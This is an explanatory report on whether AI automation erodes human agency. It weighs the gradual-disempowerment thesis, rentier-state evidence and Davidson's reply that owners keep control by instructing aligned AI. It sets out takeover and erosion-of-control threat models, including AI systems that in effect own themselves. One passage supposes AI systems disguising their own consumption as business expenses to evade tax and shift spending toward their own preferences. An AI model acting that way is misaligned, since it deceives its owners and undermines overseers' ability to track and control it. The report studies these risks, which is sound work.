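# Does AI automation erode human agency, and could limits on capability preserve it?

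## Human agency, automation and discovery: what the words mean

The effect of AI automation on human agency is disputed in the economics of artificial intelligence (AI). Older debates about machines dealt mostly with wages and jobs, but this one is about whether people who hand most of their work, and many of their decisions, to AI systems can still determine what happens to them and their societies. It also concerns a proposal to keep people in charge by holding AI systems below a set level of capability. Some of the disagreement arises because the parties use "agency", "control" and "discovery" in different senses.

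In November 2026 Amazon began letting AI agents buy software on its AWS Marketplace, an online shop for businesses. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that uses tools to carry out a task by itself. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is building a company website and needs a sign-in service for the login page. The company sets a budget and rules about which purchases need a person's approval. Within those rules the agent picks a supplier, starts a free trial, perhaps pays for a month, and carries on building. Previously it might have had to wait for approval. Matt Yanchyshyn, the Amazon vice president in charge of the marketplace, sees no point in waiting, because companies want speed and the product manager who asked for the website may not know which service to choose anyway.

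The product manager has lost almost nothing and gets a prototype sooner, but the colleague who used to sign off no longer makes that decision and has one less occasion to examine a supplier closely. The company keeps control of the budget and the rules, and Yanchyshyn holds the buyer responsible for setting them. An executive at the compliance firm Vanta told Shao that he expects a person to stay involved in every deal of seven figures or more. But writing good rules and judging large deals take knowledge, and people gain some of that knowledge by making small purchases. The Business Times' *The problem when your software supplier starts doing your job, too* raises the same worry about accountants, who learn the trade as juniors by tracking down why two figures do not match.

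Such losses can be hard for the people affected to notice, as a small experiment shows. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company let its Claude models buy and sell personal belongings on behalf of 69 of its own employees. Each employee gave a short interview about what to trade and how to bargain, and the agents then traded without asking for further approval. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and one man ended up with a second copy of a snowboard he already owned. In two parallel runs, whose deals were not carried out, each participant had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market with a median price of $12. People with the weaker model did not notice, and participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Telling agents to bargain hard made no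 statistically significant difference to the chance of a sale, or to prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had named.

The participants were volunteers from the firm that makes the models, and they traded for small sums, so the numbers are a weak guide to real markets. Still, a model they had not chosen, and whose weakness they could not detect, affected the price, even though they were broadly content and had given their instructions freely.

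### Agency and welfare

In this report, human agency means people's ability to make choices that are their own and that change what happens. Philosophers often use a broader definition, the capacity to act intentionally, which *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) gives as the standard one. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) argues that agency requires forethought, intention, and the ability to regulate one's own conduct and reflect on it, and she denies that current machines have these features. This report need not settle whether she is right, because a purchasing program replaces a buyer's decision whether or not the program intends anything.

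Both parts of the definition matter. A voter in a rigged election makes her own choice, but it changes nothing. The opposite failure, in which a person's wishes keep coming true but become less and less their own, is harder to spot. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes an AI delegate that acts on a person's stated objective while progressively narrowing the person's capacity to revise that objective.

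Individual agency is a person's control over their own decisions, including the skill and knowledge needed to decide well. Collective agency is the influence that people together have on the economy, the state and culture. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses three terms for the loss of agency. Incapacitation is people's loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Domination means that someone or something holds illegitimate power over a person. Legitimate power does not count, so a basketball coach who directs a consenting team does not disempower the players. Bales wrote about AI systems that seize power, but the terms apply equally well when people give power away.

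Incapacitation and disenfranchisement can each occur without the other. People might lead full private lives in a society whose direction none of them can affect, or keep a vigorous democracy while each of them leaves decisions about money, diet and friendships to a machine. Collective agency is also not simply the sum of individual agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), some philosophers argue that people can hold certain capabilities, such as assembly and political speech, only together with others.

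Welfare is also distinct from agency. In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen treats well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither of which can be reduced to the other. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who gives up a promising career to fight for global justice ends up poorer and less safe but still values the freedom to do it. The reverse case, in which a person gains comfort from every decision they hand over but ends up deciding very little, matters more for AI.

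*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms of disempowerment across a society. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy or even grow wealthier while their share in economic decisions shrinks. Absolute disempowerment is harsher, because people struggle to meet even basic needs amid a rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues think either could happen without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces people in many small steps and human influence declines. Rising incomes therefore don't show whether people are keeping their agency. Falling incomes would be better evidence that they are losing it, because money is one way people get what they want.

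Sen's followers add a distinction between formal and real freedom. A citizen who has the right to vote but no car, and whose polling station is 200 kilometres away, has only the formal freedom to vote. Similarly, a company can keep the right to overrule its purchasing agent but lose the real freedom to do so once nobody on its staff can judge a supplier.

### What "control" covers

People steer large institutions partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking, boycotting, choosing what to buy and pressing for regulation. Kulveit and colleagues call these explicit means of control and distinguish them from the influence people have simply because they are needed. An employer who cannot run a plant without its workers has to take some account of them, including those who never vote or join a union. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep wage earners healthy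 and educated. This tendency of economies, states and cultures to serve people because they need people to function is called implicit alignment, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that automation would remove it. The two kinds of influence overlap, since a strike is a deliberate act but has force only while the employer needs the strikers.

People who warn about "losing control" often don't say how much control people have now. On the most generous reading, humanity has control if anything that all people chose together would happen, but nobody can test that. On a more modest reading, control means that a majority gets what it wants, and people already lack that. If most citizens of a liberal democracy wanted a company to switch off a data centre, they could not simply order it to, because the company has legal protections and any new law has to pass through a legislature and perhaps the courts.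 A very large majority that cared a great deal could probably get its law eventually, if it included enough powerful people.

So control comes in degrees, and a claim that AI reduces it must compare how likely a given number of people are to get their way against given opposition, and how long it takes them, before and after the change. Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument can fairly reply that money and concentrated power skewed these odds long before AI. They can also ask who gains the influence that most people lose. Under Bales's definition, a world run by one dictator is not disenfranchised, since a human still decides. Collective agency in the sense used here would have collapsed there, and just as far as if machines made the decisions. The remedies for the two cases might differ a good deal.

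### Automation, autonomy and generality

Automation means a machine does a task that a person used to do. Kulveit and colleagues point out that past machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, and that people with calculators still had to work out what was worth calculating. Broad automation means machines do most of the tasks people now do, across most occupations, at lower cost.

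Autonomy is the degree to which a system pursues a task without a person directing or approving the steps. The medical paper on agentic AI distinguishes a person who takes part in the decisions from one who only supervises, and notes that a hospital may need different arrangements for different work. Generality is the range of tasks that one system can do. One of Bales's examples of superhuman ability, a program that predicts the structure of proteins better than any person, has very little generality.

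Autonomy, generality and the ability to discover new things vary independently. A washing machine runs its cycle unattended but can do nothing else. A chatbot that waits for a person after every answer is very general but has little autonomy. Amazon's purchasing agents have considerable autonomy within their budgets but find only products already in the catalogue.

### Three grades of discovery

Discovery means producing knowledge or methods that nobody had before, as opposed to applying what is known. Novelty is hard to check. In January 2026 an OpenAI model produced proofs for several open problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that one of these problems was a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test. Most of the clear examples come from mathematics, where people can check whether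 an answer is right without a laboratory. It is useful to grade discoveries by how much people still contribute.

In *scored search*, people set the goal and a way to score answers, and the machine looks for answers that score higher. Liu describes systems in which a model proposes a construction and a program rates it, which works best when the goal is a number a computer can calculate. Researchers have found new counterexamples in graph theory this way. The machine searches only within a space that people defined, though Liu concedes that the line between clever search and genuine intelligence is debatable.

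*Solving a posed problem* takes more, because people supply the question with no guarantee that an answer exists or that known methods will reach it. These problems vary enormously in difficulty. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a collection of problems chosen by the curator of the main website on Erdős's questions, acknowledges that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of familiar techniques. It names a few exceptions, including a conjecture about distances between points in the plane that an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. Only a month earlier, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) had found no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own outside tightly constrained searches. By August, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of papers with substantive AI use, counted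 717 records of named open problems, of which 103 remained open and 93 were partly resolved. These counts don't give a success rate, because mathematicians seldom write papers about failed attempts.

*Open-ended discovery* means choosing new problems and explaining what the answers mean. Liu divides mathematical research into six stages: proposing conjectures (which Liu calls "discovery"), solving, verifying, understanding why a proof works, communicating it, and applying it. Liu's systems cover solving and verifying. Even a highly autonomous system may not choose its own problems. At the top level of autonomy in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), an agent runs experiments for hours or days, but a person supplies the idea or question. Choosing problems without explaining the answers would also fall short of open-ended discovery. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* imagines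 an AI that pursues whatever it finds interesting and builds a separate "AI mathematics" that people may not care about.

The grades measure who sets the direction of inquiry and whether people can follow the result, because those are what bear on agency. They do not measure difficulty, and a problem posed long ago may demand far more ingenuity than a newly chosen one.

### Four positions and two questions

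Kulveit and colleagues hold that broad automation can erode human influence even if AI improves only gradually. Others answer that people keep control as long as they own the systems and tell them what to do, much as Yanchyshyn's customers set budgets and rules. A third view is that the danger lies in discovery, because people can understand and correct machines that apply known methods but not machines that go beyond human knowledge. Advocates of capability limits want rules or designs that stop AI systems from exceeding a set level of autonomy, generality, accuracy, computing power or ability to make discoveries, as in proposals for "Tool AI" that stays under human direction.

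The historian Yuval Harari, whom Margaryan quotes and disagrees with, calls AI the first technology that can "make decisions and invent new ideas by itself". Harari combines two powers that this dispute separates. If handing over decisions is enough to erode agency, banning machines that invent would leave most of the harm in place. If the harm requires discovery, society could automate widely and ban only invention by machines. The first question is therefore whether harm to agency requires discovery. The second is whether anyone could maintain a limit, given that rivals gain by crossing it and that the boundary between applying and discovering may be blurred.

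By November 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of work on both sides of that boundary. The Business Times describes a supplier, Superunit, whose agents trace a job applicant's past employer, make the calls and deliver a completed employment check, with no charge if they cannot confirm the details. In research, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after several independent programs had checked its 17 million lines of code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that no human could read through it. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's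 Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end and that he had yet to master much of the mathematics around the proof.

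## The case that broad automation removes human influence

The argument that Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025 does not need a machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis. It needs machines that keep accounts, drive lorries, answer complaints, write advertisements and guard borders more cheaply than people do. A second version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared the same year at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. It is a position paper, which argues for a view and reports no experiment, so it stands or falls on its reasoning and on the history it draws on. The argument has six claims:

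1. People take part in large "societal systems", such as economies and governments, whose outcomes shape everyone's future. These systems are fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate acts, such as voting, and implicit alignment, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent.
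3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If misalignment goes far enough, people become disempowered, unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the end they may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

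These claims apply even to AI that makes no discoveries and does not seek power. A program can replace a worker just by doing existing work at lower cost. Suppose a retailer's AI orders stock exactly as the owners wish and a ministry's AI processes benefit applications exactly as the law requires. The retailer and the ministry no longer need their clerks, so the clerks lose whatever influence came from being needed. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to preserve human influence.

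The word "incremental" in their title can mislead, because it describes AI improving without a sudden jump and says little about how capable AI ends up. They assume systems that eventually match or beat people in nearly all cognitive work. Their bleakest scenarios also assume laws too complex for people to follow, markets too fast for them to join, and culture that outruns human understanding. The argument therefore requires very capable AI, even if that AI cannot invent things.

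Historians and economists can check the argument's claims about the past and present: that institutions rely on human labour, that this reliance has given people influence, and that companies use money to sway governments. Nobody has observed an economy that can do without most people's work, so claims about what institutions would do in one are conjecture, based on analogy and on reasoning about incentives.

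### Wages, competition and skill

Anyone with a little money in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas do the work that supplies it, most of them for their own gain. The customer can pay because they also do work that somebody values. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US output, and the labour share, the part of national income that pays for work, at about 60% for over a century. So far, people have done most of the producing and, through their spending, decided much of what the economy produces. If broad automation lets firms get the same work from machines, the income that now pays for work would go to whoever owns the machines. Households would then have less to spend, and so less influence over what is produced, unless they own capital or the state gives them money.

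Firms could bring this about without anyone wanting the overall result. A company that has people check every decision pays more and acts later than a rival that lets software decide. Training a human expert takes years, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Firms that employ people must also follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social contributions, and few equivalent rules apply to AI. Tax law also favours automation. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that governments generally tax labour more heavily than capital and treat an AI model as capital even when it does a worker's job.

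In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe how AI might replace workers at a large office-based firm. The firm first hires fewer graduates, because its best junior staff can do more with AI. Then it stops entry-level hiring, and managers wait for a recession or a bad quarter to lay people off. Later, AI systems replace middle managers, and eventually only the top executives remain, directing AI agents. Drago and Laine acknowledge that the last step, in which boards replace the chief executive as well, is their most speculative. They also say that regulation, unions, high costs, sceptical investors, and industries that trade on prestige or personal contact could slow the process. Competition has spread cheaper methods many times before, but it would push firms through all these stages only if AI became better than people at long-range planning and judgement.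 Drago and Laine see some hope that people will hold out for years in those areas.

Even the expectation of automation can weaken people's position. Suppose an accounting firm spends three years training each recruit and recovers the cost over the next five. If the partners believe that software will do the work in four years, they should stop recruiting now, and a school-leaver who shares that belief should study something else. Four years later, the firm is short of trained accountants whether or not the software works well, and buying it looks like the only option. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. They give no figures, but researchers could look for it in training budgets and course enrolments long before automation is complete.

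Rising wages early on would not refute the argument. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. Because the argument is consistent with both rising and falling wages, it is hard to refute while the answer still matters, which is a weakness even if the model is right.

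In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that people could not simply reverse automation once they saw it eroding their control. Once AI-managed firms set the pace of business, everybody else needs more AI to keep up. The systems begin with emails and paperwork and go on to run departments and supply chains. In time, essential infrastructure and markets cannot work without them, people have lost the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off would take away people's livelihoods. Armies are in the same position, because a force that gave up AI would lose to one that kept it. In this account, people lose control through small decisions that each save time or money, without anyone seizing power.

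Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this "erosion of control" from two faster routes, in which someone deliberately releases a dangerous agent or automated AI research advances faster than its safeguards. Of the three, only automated research requires machines that can make discoveries. But their account of erosion is a scenario without data, and one of their comparisons can be used to argue against it. They compare AI infrastructure to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. Yet people still run the grids, set the prices and repair the lines after a storm. People lose control of a technology they depend on only when they also lose the knowledge or authority to direct it.

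### What the state needs from people

Governments have needed their people to provide money, serve as soldiers and officials, and obey the law. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that these needs did much to make states more responsive. A government that wanted an educated workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues add that investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations of autocratic rule.

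To see how automation could change the finances, suppose a country produces 100 units of output, workers receive 60% of it as wages, and the government taxes all income at 30%. Automation then doubles output and cuts workers' share to 10%.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Labour share | 60% | 10% |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax on other income | 12 | 54 |
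| Total revenue | 30 | 60 |

The government is twice as rich, but wages now supply a tenth of its revenue instead of three fifths. Neglecting schools and clinics, which used to damage the government's finances, would now barely affect them. The change is larger than the table shows. Before automation, a general strike would have cost the government far more than 18, since idle factories earn no profits to tax. After automation, the machines would keep running during a strike.

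Taxing wages harder would not restore the old balance. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of output:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ output = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

Here s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to tax. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the ceiling is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, and less than 10% of output when the labour share is 10%. In the invented country, even the harshest possible tax on wages would raise about 19 out of an output of 200.

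The flat rate of 30% is generous to the government, because it assumes that officials can tax capital as heavily as labour. If they could tax other income at only 15%, revenue would rise from 24 to 33, and the share from wages would still fall from three quarters to under a fifth. Irwin and colleagues also warn that multinational AI companies can book their profits in low-tax countries, so a government could become poorer as well as less dependent on its workers. They recommend taxes on spending for as long as people remain the main consumers. Such taxes could preserve some of people's influence, because a government that relied on them would need households with money to spend, though it might have to hand out much of that money itself.

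Soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways. If rulers harm the population too badly, forces drawn from it may overthrow them or let others do so. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints. Drago and Laine take a precedent from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article on competition between states. Bronze was so scarce that only a small chariot-riding elite could fight with it, and that elite held power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power spread more widely. Evidence that old supports only a loose comparison, but it suggests that military technology can change whose support a ruler needs.

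Automation may also weaken the influence that citizens and officials have because governments need their cooperation. Most people pay their taxes and obey the law without constant coercion, and the officials who apply the rules use judgement in hard cases. If software drafts, interprets and enforces the law, governments rely less on that cooperation, and citizens may need an AI just to find out what they are legally required to do. Elections would continue, but Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what current law is.

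Pensioners are a difficult case for this argument. Most of them earn no wages and none of them fight, yet democratic governments court them and pay them large sums, so the vote itself seems to give them influence. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and that no democracy has ever had an electorate in which almost nobody's work was needed. This is a fair reply, but it implies that nobody knows how far the power of the vote depends on voters being needed. Critics such as Tom Davidson add that people might keep their influence by owning AI systems and telling them what to do.

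### Culture, and how losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs, values and practices as well as art and media, and they use evolutionary theory to explain why it mostly suits people. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they have all needed people to carry them. A recipe or a way of settling disputes spreads because the communities that adopt it do well. A destructive ideology can spread too, but it tends to disappear when the community that holds it loses out to others, which limits its damage. AI systems that create, pass on and select ideas could weaken that limit. They could also speed up cultural change. Societies took decades to become somewhat wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive feeds, and they would have less time to learn about convincing fakes and charming artificial partners.

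Part of this has already happened. AI systems produce songs, pictures and essays in bulk, and a 2024 study by Porter and Machery, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, found that readers could not tell AI poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more highly. Some people describe chatbots as close friends. A culture that AI systems carry on largely among themselves is conjecture. Kulveit and colleagues give "Sydney" as an early example, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies then produced the same personality after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney first spread because people found it fascinating and wrote about it, so it is weak evidence that a culture can continue without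 people.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the three systems will keep one another in order, as when a government regulates an industry, because the links between them carry harmful influence as readily as helpful influence. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape policy and public attitudes. But doctors, courts and voters also pushed governments to restrict smoking, so links between systems don't by themselves predict a decline in human influence. The prediction also depends on the claim that all the systems face the same pull at once: AI companies gain by lobbying against regulation, governments gain by racing one another, and some individuals want less stigma attached to relationships with AI.

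Attempts to repair one system can also strain another, as the invented country shows. Its workers kept 42 after tax (60 minus 18) before automation and keep 14 afterwards. The government has 30 more than it used to, so it could pay them the missing 28, leaving no worker poorer, and still have 2 left over. But two thirds of the workers' income would then come from a government that gets only a tenth of its revenue from their wages. This would reverse the earlier relationship, giving the state economic leverage over the workers. Kulveit and colleagues see similar trouble with the other obvious remedies. A government that protects people from harmful AI culture gains power over what they read and believe. Giving voters more direct power over the government makes politics more exposed to AI's influence on their opinions.

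### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The compensated workers illustrate relative disempowerment. They can buy as much as before, but their after-tax income has fallen from 42% to 21% of the country's output, and most of it depends on other people's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect this condition to look like prosperity, with fast economic growth, falling crime, better public services, and elections held on schedule. For culture, they compare it to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than in the past while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

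Absolute disempowerment could happen in several ways. AI-run businesses might bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until ordinary people could not afford them, a danger that Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz raised in 2018. Markets might stop maintaining supply chains that only people use. Entertainment could become almost free while food or housing became unaffordable. Governments might come to treat human participation as a source of error or a security risk and design systems that exclude it. Kulveit and colleagues think such disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, since human flourishing takes a substantial share of the world's resources.

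The relative form follows fairly directly if the labour share collapses and people also hand over their decisions, but the absolute form requires further assumptions. In the invented country, the government could probably keep everyone fed with a modest part of its 60. People would starve only if it were unwilling or unable to spend even that, and a government with little incentive to look after people might still do so. Competition might prevent this if any government that spent money on its citizens fell behind rivals that spent it on data centres. Drago and Laine make this argument about a universal basic income. History supports it only in part, since rich countries have long paid for both welfare states and armies.

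The two accounts also differ about who would gain. Drago and Laine expect governments, companies and wealthy individuals to benefit, with people still in control at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues take that possibility seriously but add another, in which so many decisions pass to AI systems that no group of people is really in charge, and some AI systems may in effect own themselves. Redistribution and limits on concentrated power would address the first outcome much better than the second.

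### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get most of their income from sources other than their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and they use the term "resource curse" for the harm that natural wealth can do to a country's economy or politics. Drago and Laine adapt the phrase to "intelligence curse", meaning that governments and companies would lose their incentive to invest in people once their income came from AI. They apply the idea to the common reply that parents will always want human teachers for their children. Even if parents do, a government that gains nothing from educated workers has little reason to pay for schools.

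Drago and Laine's examples vary in quality. They begin with the Democratic Republic of Congo. The country has over $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, and about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But untapped minerals bring a government no revenue, and in the passage Drago and Laine quote, the World Bank blames conflict, political upheaval and authoritarian rule.

A better test compares countries with similar oil income. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues, who repeat the oil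 comparison, write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the Omani figures. Eibl and Hertog attribute much of the difference between Oman and Equatorial Guinea to fear, arguing that autocrats who faced a credible threat of revolt built welfare states. So a ruler whose income does not depend on citizens can neglect them, but will not necessarily do so.

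The statistical evidence that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer is stronger than the essays suggest. Ross (2015) reviewed hundreds of studies in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and concluded that oil has this effect. No country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960, and a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil has a negative effect on democracy. The evidence is weaker than the essays suggest on other points. Ross stresses that the effect appears only under certain conditions, which scholars disagree about, and that it seems to date from after the 1970s. Nearly all the data are observational.

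Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dispute even the central finding. They argue that comparing countries confuses the effect of oil with lasting differences between them. They followed each country over time, using data back to 1800, and found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule. Many of their calculations pointed to a benefit. Andersen and Ross published a reply, which Ross lists among several studies in which the harmful effect remains after researchers allow for fixed differences between countries. If the effect began only in the 1970s, averaging over data since 1800 could easily hide it. Ross adds that badly governed countries attract less exploration and so tend to find less oil, which would make oil look less harmful than it is. On balance the evidence favours some effect on autocracies, though a serious minority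 of researchers disagrees.

It is harder to judge how much of this applies to AI. Ross (2018), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reports considerable disagreement about the mechanisms, and the comparison with AI depends on one of them, a government that does not need its people's taxes. Petroleum is the only natural resource consistently associated with less democracy and worse institutions. Nobody has carefully tested why oil differs from copper or timber, so nobody can say with confidence which of them AI income would resemble. Evidence that oil keeps autocrats in power also does not show that it turns democracies into autocracies, which is the greater worry for most countries where AI companies operate.

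Norway is the best-known counterexample. It gets about 30% of state revenue from oil, and its sovereign wealth fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine also quote, explains that Norway already had a stable democracy, a capable civil service with little corruption, working courts and an attentive press when it struck oil. Consistent with his account, a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine propose using state budgets as a warning sign for the intelligence curse. In the average rich country, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in 2022. The warning sign is a budget that looks less like that and more like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia (75% from oil) or Congo (about a third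 from mining). Norway's place on that list shows that the sign is unreliable, because a government that no longer needs its people's taxes may still answer to them.

Drago and Laine nevertheless expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, which is one reason Saudi Arabia is trying to build up other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. Oil states also still need people to pump the oil, staff the ministries and serve as soldiers, and AI and robots might eventually do all of that. Drago and Laine don't trust the Omani route either, in which rulers give way to the threat of revolt, because those rulers can return to repression later. With AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones, they might see a revolt coming and stop it before it became a threat. Oil states offer no precedent for suppressing revolt this way, because they have all depended on human soldiers.

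## The case that people keep control by owning and instructing AI

In the last section's invented country, automation left workers dependent on the government, but it raised the after-tax income of people who lived on profits and rents from 28 to 126. These people had never relied on being needed as workers, so automation did not weaken their bargaining position. Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument start from cases like this one. If somebody owns the machines and the machines follow the owner's instructions, it is not obvious that anyone has lost control.

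### Delegation as a form of agency

Someone who hires a good lawyer gives up many small decisions about her case and is more likely to win it. People make the same trade with surgeons and fund managers, and few feel diminished by it. The number of decisions a person makes is therefore a poor measure of their agency, which also depends on whether their choices change anything.

The researcher Tom Davidson takes this further in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a critique of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He objects that the paper treats handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and compares keeping them in charge of big decisions to putting a ten-year-old in charge. In his view, aligned AI, meaning AI that faithfully serves the people it works for, could handle hard problems better and so increase people's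 effective control.

But the lawyer's client keeps her agency only if she can find out how the case is going and dismiss the lawyer if it is going badly. Her aims must also remain her own, which they would not if the lawyer talked her into wanting whatever was easiest to deliver. The employees in Anthropic's trading experiment were content with their agents and could not tell when they had a weak one, so the first condition can fail without anybody noticing.

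### Misaligned machines or a powerful few

Davidson argues that every convincing story of gradual disempowerment is about one of two other dangers. Either AI systems don't serve their owners, which is misalignment, or they do and a small group ends up with most of the power. He takes both dangers seriously but doubts that all humans could lose control while AI does what it is told. He guesses that this is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He gives no calculation for the figure and describes the essay as rough notes from a couple of days' thinking.

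Davidson concedes that only a small fraction of people would own significant capital by default, and that a state has less incentive to look after citizens whose work it doesn't need. He also accepts that power could concentrate without anyone plotting to seize it, if elites let competition take its course. His forecast for a clerk with no savings is much the same as that of Kulveit and colleagues, but they disagree about whether anyone would still be in charge at the top.

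In the comments beneath the essay, Kulveit asked what "aligned" meant. If it means that a system does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well, he thinks people could still lose control. If it means that a system does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he accepts that disempowerment requires misalignment. Davidson replied that even the weaker kind of alignment would leave him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

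One co-author added that faithful AI might perform worse than less faithful AI, in which case firms would choose not to build it even though they knew how. The co-author accepted that this would still be misalignment, but competition would cause it rather than ignorance, so the remedy would be different. Engineers can repair a system that ignores its owner, but better engineering may not help if owners keep choosing the less faithful system because it makes more money.

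### Living on capital

Davidson's economic argument is that if machines do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. They don't need to understand the economy they own, because AI advisers can invest for them, as venture capitalists do for clients now. Competition doesn't obviously push owners out either, since someone who lets AI earn as much as possible without supervision can still keep the proceeds.

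Davidson also considers a world in which AI systems earn wages. Suppose a system earns $10 an hour and its computing power costs $2. Firms would add more copies until competition pushed the wage down towards $2, leaving the systems almost nothing to save or spend as they liked. Human income from capital would then far exceed AI income. If wages stayed high, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. A co-author replied that the same reasoning about competition would imply that no company could ever grow, because its revenue would fall to its costs. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the surplus and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson conceded that AI wages would probably not fall all the way to running costs, though he expected them to come close. He also found it interesting that AI systems might disguise their own consumption as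 business expenses, which would shift spending towards their preferences and avoid tax.

Kulveit's main economic objection is that property exists only as long as a state enforces it. Without wages, people in Britain or the United States would depend much more heavily on the courts and the tax office, though they tend to think of their property as secure. Davidson asked why they would be more dependent, given that property already depends entirely on the state. A co-author answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry. That seems right, since wages give people some protection against bad government that income from capital doesn't.

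Owning the right things may also be difficult. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave a historical example in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth. AI advisers might have told the aristocrats to buy shares in cotton mills, but people can't always act on such advice. One of the paper's co-authors pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The reply was that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so humans would keep the wealth, but it would be concentrated among those allowed to invest.

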